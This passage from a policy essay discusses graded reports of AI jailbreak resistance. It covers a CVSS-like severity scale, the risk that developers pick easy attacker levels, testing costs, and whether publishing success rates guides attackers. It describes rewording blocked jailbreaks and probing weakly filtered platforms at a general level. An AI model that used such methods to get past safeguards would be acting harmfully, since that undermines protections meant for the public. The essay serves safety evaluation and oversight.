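In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, 2026). Ferreira compares it to CVSS, the standard scale for rating software vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber had already asked, in *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, what two decades of CVSS could teach people who score jailbreaks. One difference from software vulnerabilities is that attackers can often reword a blocked jailbreak until it works again,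 whereas a software patch usually closes a particular flaw for good.

A severity score describes one known attack, so it can't replace a graded test. But a developer can use it to see which row of the table is out of date. For example, if someone publishes a CJS-4 jailbreak on a forum, the old Level 2 result no longer holds.

### Objections to graded reports

A table of percentages can look more exact than it is. In the filled-in example, skilled amateurs achieved four more cyber goals on the developer's own service than copiers did, and one unusually talented copier could have made up the difference. The attacker levels and the choice of goals also depend on judgement. Developers can reduce the problem by publishing counts, intervals and individual runs, and by using the results only to check whether a rate is clearly above or below a limit. Reporting a single overall percentage instead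 would leave the same errors in place and make them impossible for readers to see.

The objection about who chooses the level is more serious. A developer could test at all five levels, see that its biology safeguards fail from Level 4 upwards, and then claim that Level 3 had always been its standard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that companies' frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority for decisions.

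Registering the required level and the limit before the test would prevent the most obvious abuse. Publishing the whole table also helps, because readers can apply a stricter standard than the developer did. But a developer can still register a low level. Timm and colleagues propose a minimum standard for all developers, partly because attackers can switch between models. A common minimum makes it harder for developers to compete by choosing an easy attacker to test against, though a voluntary minimum applies only to companies that accept it.

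Cost is an obstacle for small developers. The tests behind the invented table took almost 7,000 hours of testers' time, including 4,800 for the result on specialist teams in biology. At an illustrative wage of $100 an hour, that result cost about $1 million, including accounts and computing. The first three biology results together cost about $17,000, so a small developer that needs to stop only skilled amateurs can avoid most of the expense.

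A developer may be able to skip even more testing if a specialist team gets no useful help from the model with its safeguards removed. Weaker attackers would then have little to gain from a jailbreak, and the developer can make its case with a test that takes 100 hours. This doesn't help a small company whose model is as capable as the leading ones. The company's size is a poor reason to test less, because its model can do just as much harm.

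Detailed results might also guide attackers. Anyone who read the table would know to try the partner's platform and to choose cyber over biology. *STREAM* recommends leaving sensitive details out of the public report and giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms in the report what it has seen. Gray Swan publishes its success rates but keeps its test items private.

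The same approach would work for graded reports. Developers can publish the attackers, budgets, broad classes of attack and success rates without publishing any working prompts. They could also delay a result like the one for the partner's platform until someone has installed the missing filter, if they set a deadline. Publishing still carries some risk, but keeping the rates secret offers limited protection, since attackers can find a badly defended product with little effort by trying several, as FAR.AI did with its random search. Customers and regulators mostly have to rely on what developers publish.
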